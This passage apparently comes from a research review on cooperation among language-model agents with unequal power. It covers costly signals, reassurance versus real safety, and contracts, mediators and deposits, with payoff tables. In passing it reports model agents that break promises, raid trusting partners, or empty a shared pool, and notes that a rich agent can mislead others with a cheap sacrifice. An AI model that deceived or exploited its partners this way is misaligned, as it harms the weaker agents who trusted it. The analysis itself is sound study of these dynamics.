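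Destroying money as a signal doesn't work against a raider that behaves well for nine rounds and raids in the tenth, because that raider gains 43 units on average, more than a peaceful partner does. In a one-round game, destroying any amount of money would also fail, because being trusted is worth 7 units to the raider and only 4 to the peaceful partner.

Wealth makes it harder to interpret a sacrifice as a sign of peaceful intent. Destroying 10 units uses up a third of a rich partner's savings but all of an equal partner's, so a rich agent can mislead others by giving up a smaller share of what it has. Giving up the means to raid would be a better signal, because a raider wants to keep them and because the weaker agent becomes safer even if the strong agent isn't sincere. There seem to be no experiments with unequal language-model agents that compare signals requiring little sacrifice with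 signals requiring a large one.

### Reassurance without safety

Remedies that change how a weak agent perceives a richer partner's intent can make the agent less afraid without making it safer. Suppose the partner has a 50% chance of raiding, and a friendly message lowers the agent's estimate to 20% without changing the actual risk. The estimate is now below the one-third threshold, so the agent joins the project. It then gains an average of 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 units, less than the 3 it would have gained by working alone.

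If the experimenter instead halves what a raid can take, from 4 units to 2, the agent gains an average of 3.25 units by joining. It can keep its estimate of 50% and still be right to cooperate. In an experiment that recorded only the cooperation rate, both changes would look equally successful.

Reputation can mislead in the same way. About 90% of the gossip in Ren and colleagues' energy scenario was positive, and agents that others gossiped about more had better reputations. Most of these agents were cooperative, so the praise may have been deserved. But agents that rarely pass on bad news would be slow to warn each other about a dangerous agent. In Abdurahman and colleagues' town, peaceful contact was associated with less hostility. Such contact could also calm an agent without changing what the other group can do.

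Reassurance is still valuable when the weaker agent's fear is mistaken. Researchers should therefore test a remedy with both harmless partners and partners that raid, and check what the weaker agent earns with each.

### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of these arrangements. Six models played four social dilemmas against each other. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under mediation, players could let a mediator decide for them. Everyone knew the mediator's plan in advance, and its actions could depend on who had delegated. Under contracts, players could agree on payments to each other that depended on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use.

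The second column of results shows the average after a simulated population had shifted towards the models that scored best:

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation** | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Reputation with partners' histories** | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

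Contracts and mediation did best at first, but repetition did almost as well once the weaker models had become rare. Contracts did better than mediation early on partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a good mediator.

The players had equal resources, but the models differed in capability. GPT-4o's average score rose from −0.13 without any arrangement to 0.45 with contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning rose from 0.13 to 1.14. Scores can exceed 1 because contracts move points between players. The newer model gained more, so a more capable agent would have good reason to accept such contracts.

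One of the four games, the trust game, also had unequal roles. The first player decides whether to invest more money with the second. The second can then share the proceeds, giving each player 10 points, or keep all 20. A contract that made the second player give up 10 points for not sharing would remove the temptation to keep everything. Most models often failed to write a contract that worked in this game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 83% of the time and the others between 50% and 67%.

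Tewolde and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, all these arrangements can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. When resources are unequal, a rich player may not prefer cooperation. In the earlier example based on Hauser and colleagues' work, a rich player with 45 units ends up with 44 by cooperating, so the proof doesn't cover that outcome. But the poorer player gains 34 units, and a contract could transfer a few of them to the rich player, which repetition alone can't do.

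### Contracts between unequal agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts between a stronger and a weaker player. Two copies of the same model crossed a small board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One player's chips were almost all red and the other's almost all blue. On 40 of the 80 boards, the red player could reach the goal alone, while the blue player needed at least one chip from the red player. Each player scored 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it had left.

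In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. The most effective contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program made the payments automatically. A player that had run out of the promised chips scored zero for the whole game.

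On the unequal boards, this contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Models accepted contracts 86% of the time across all the boards, so many stronger players probably accepted contracts that gained them little. About half of these contracts on unequal boards had both players pay for the same number of squares, although the stronger player could have asked for more.

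A stronger player that bargained harder might refuse such a deal. Another type of contract let players promise part of the points they would earn for finishing, so the weaker player could offer points in return for help. On the unequal boards, stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead in these deals on average. Such transfers may be necessary to get a strong agent to sign, but they also let it take most of the gains.

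Whether a contract helped also depended on its form. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with the automatic contract, 61% without a contract, and 46% when a judge model had to interpret their ordinary-language negotiation. Players with judge-interpreted contracts traded less, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

### A deposit that restrains the king

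A deposit lets a strong agent keep its power but makes it expensive to misuse. Borah's simulation has no sanctions, so the following example is untested, but its payoff rule makes the smallest effective deposit easy to calculate. A king keeps a third of each dollar it takes from the pool and receives a quarter of each dollar it leaves. If the peasants leave *R* dollars and the king's share is *s*, emptying the pool instead of taking only its share gains the king

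$$\frac{R - s}{3} - \frac{R - s}{4} = \frac{R - s}{12}$$

Suppose the pool is full in the last month and each peasant takes $15. The peasants leave $75 and the king's share is $15, so emptying the pool gains the king $60/12 = $5. Any deposit above $5 therefore removes the king's incentive to empty the pool, provided it is certain to forfeit the deposit for doing so and gets none of it back. In earlier months, a king that thinks ahead already limits its take to protect its later income.

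The deposit has to be larger under some conditions:

| Condition in the last month | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| **Peasants take $15 each** | $5.00 |
| **Forfeited money goes equally to all four agents** | $6.67 |
| **Peasants take nothing** | $8.75 |
| **King forfeits the deposit only half the time** | $10.00 |

Each agent's deposit has to match what that agent could gain by breaking the deal. A peasant that takes $30 instead of $15 gains only $1.25, so a deposit just above that would be enough to restrain it. If all four agents posted the same small deposit, it would restrain the peasants but not the king.

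Whether the king would agree depends on what the peasants would do otherwise. These are the earnings in the last month:

| Arrangement | King | Each peasant |
|---|---|---|
| **No deposits, peasants take $15 each, king empties the pool** | $25 | $5 |
| **No deposits, peasants take $30 each, king empties the pool** | $10 | $10 |
| **Deposits posted, everyone takes $15** | $20 | $20 |

The king should accept the deal if it expects the peasants to take $30 each, because the deal would double its earnings, but refuse if it expects them to take only $15 anyway, because the deal would then cost it $5. Peasants that trust the king unconditionally therefore give it the least reason to bind itself. They could still persuade it by paying it slightly more than $1.67 each, which would leave them with over $18 instead of $5.

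A mediator could achieve much the same result by taking $15 for each agent if all four delegated, and $30 for each peasant if the king refused. The king would then earn $20 by delegating and at most $10 by refusing.

A $5 deposit deters a king that calculates correctly, but if the king empties the pool anyway, it doesn't cover the $45 the peasants would lose between them. This is a risk because several models' kings emptied the pool in the first month. In a separate test, the six models Borah examined chose the sustainable strategy over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time, so at least some of these kings failed to act on a calculation they could do. A deposit might help by making the loss immediate, but peasants facing an unreliable king would be safer asking for a $45 deposit.

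The deposit must also be held where the king can't access it. In a simulation, the program can hold the money and check how much the king takes. Outside a simulation, the weaker agents would need a third party that the king can't overrule, which is harder to find the more powerful the king is.
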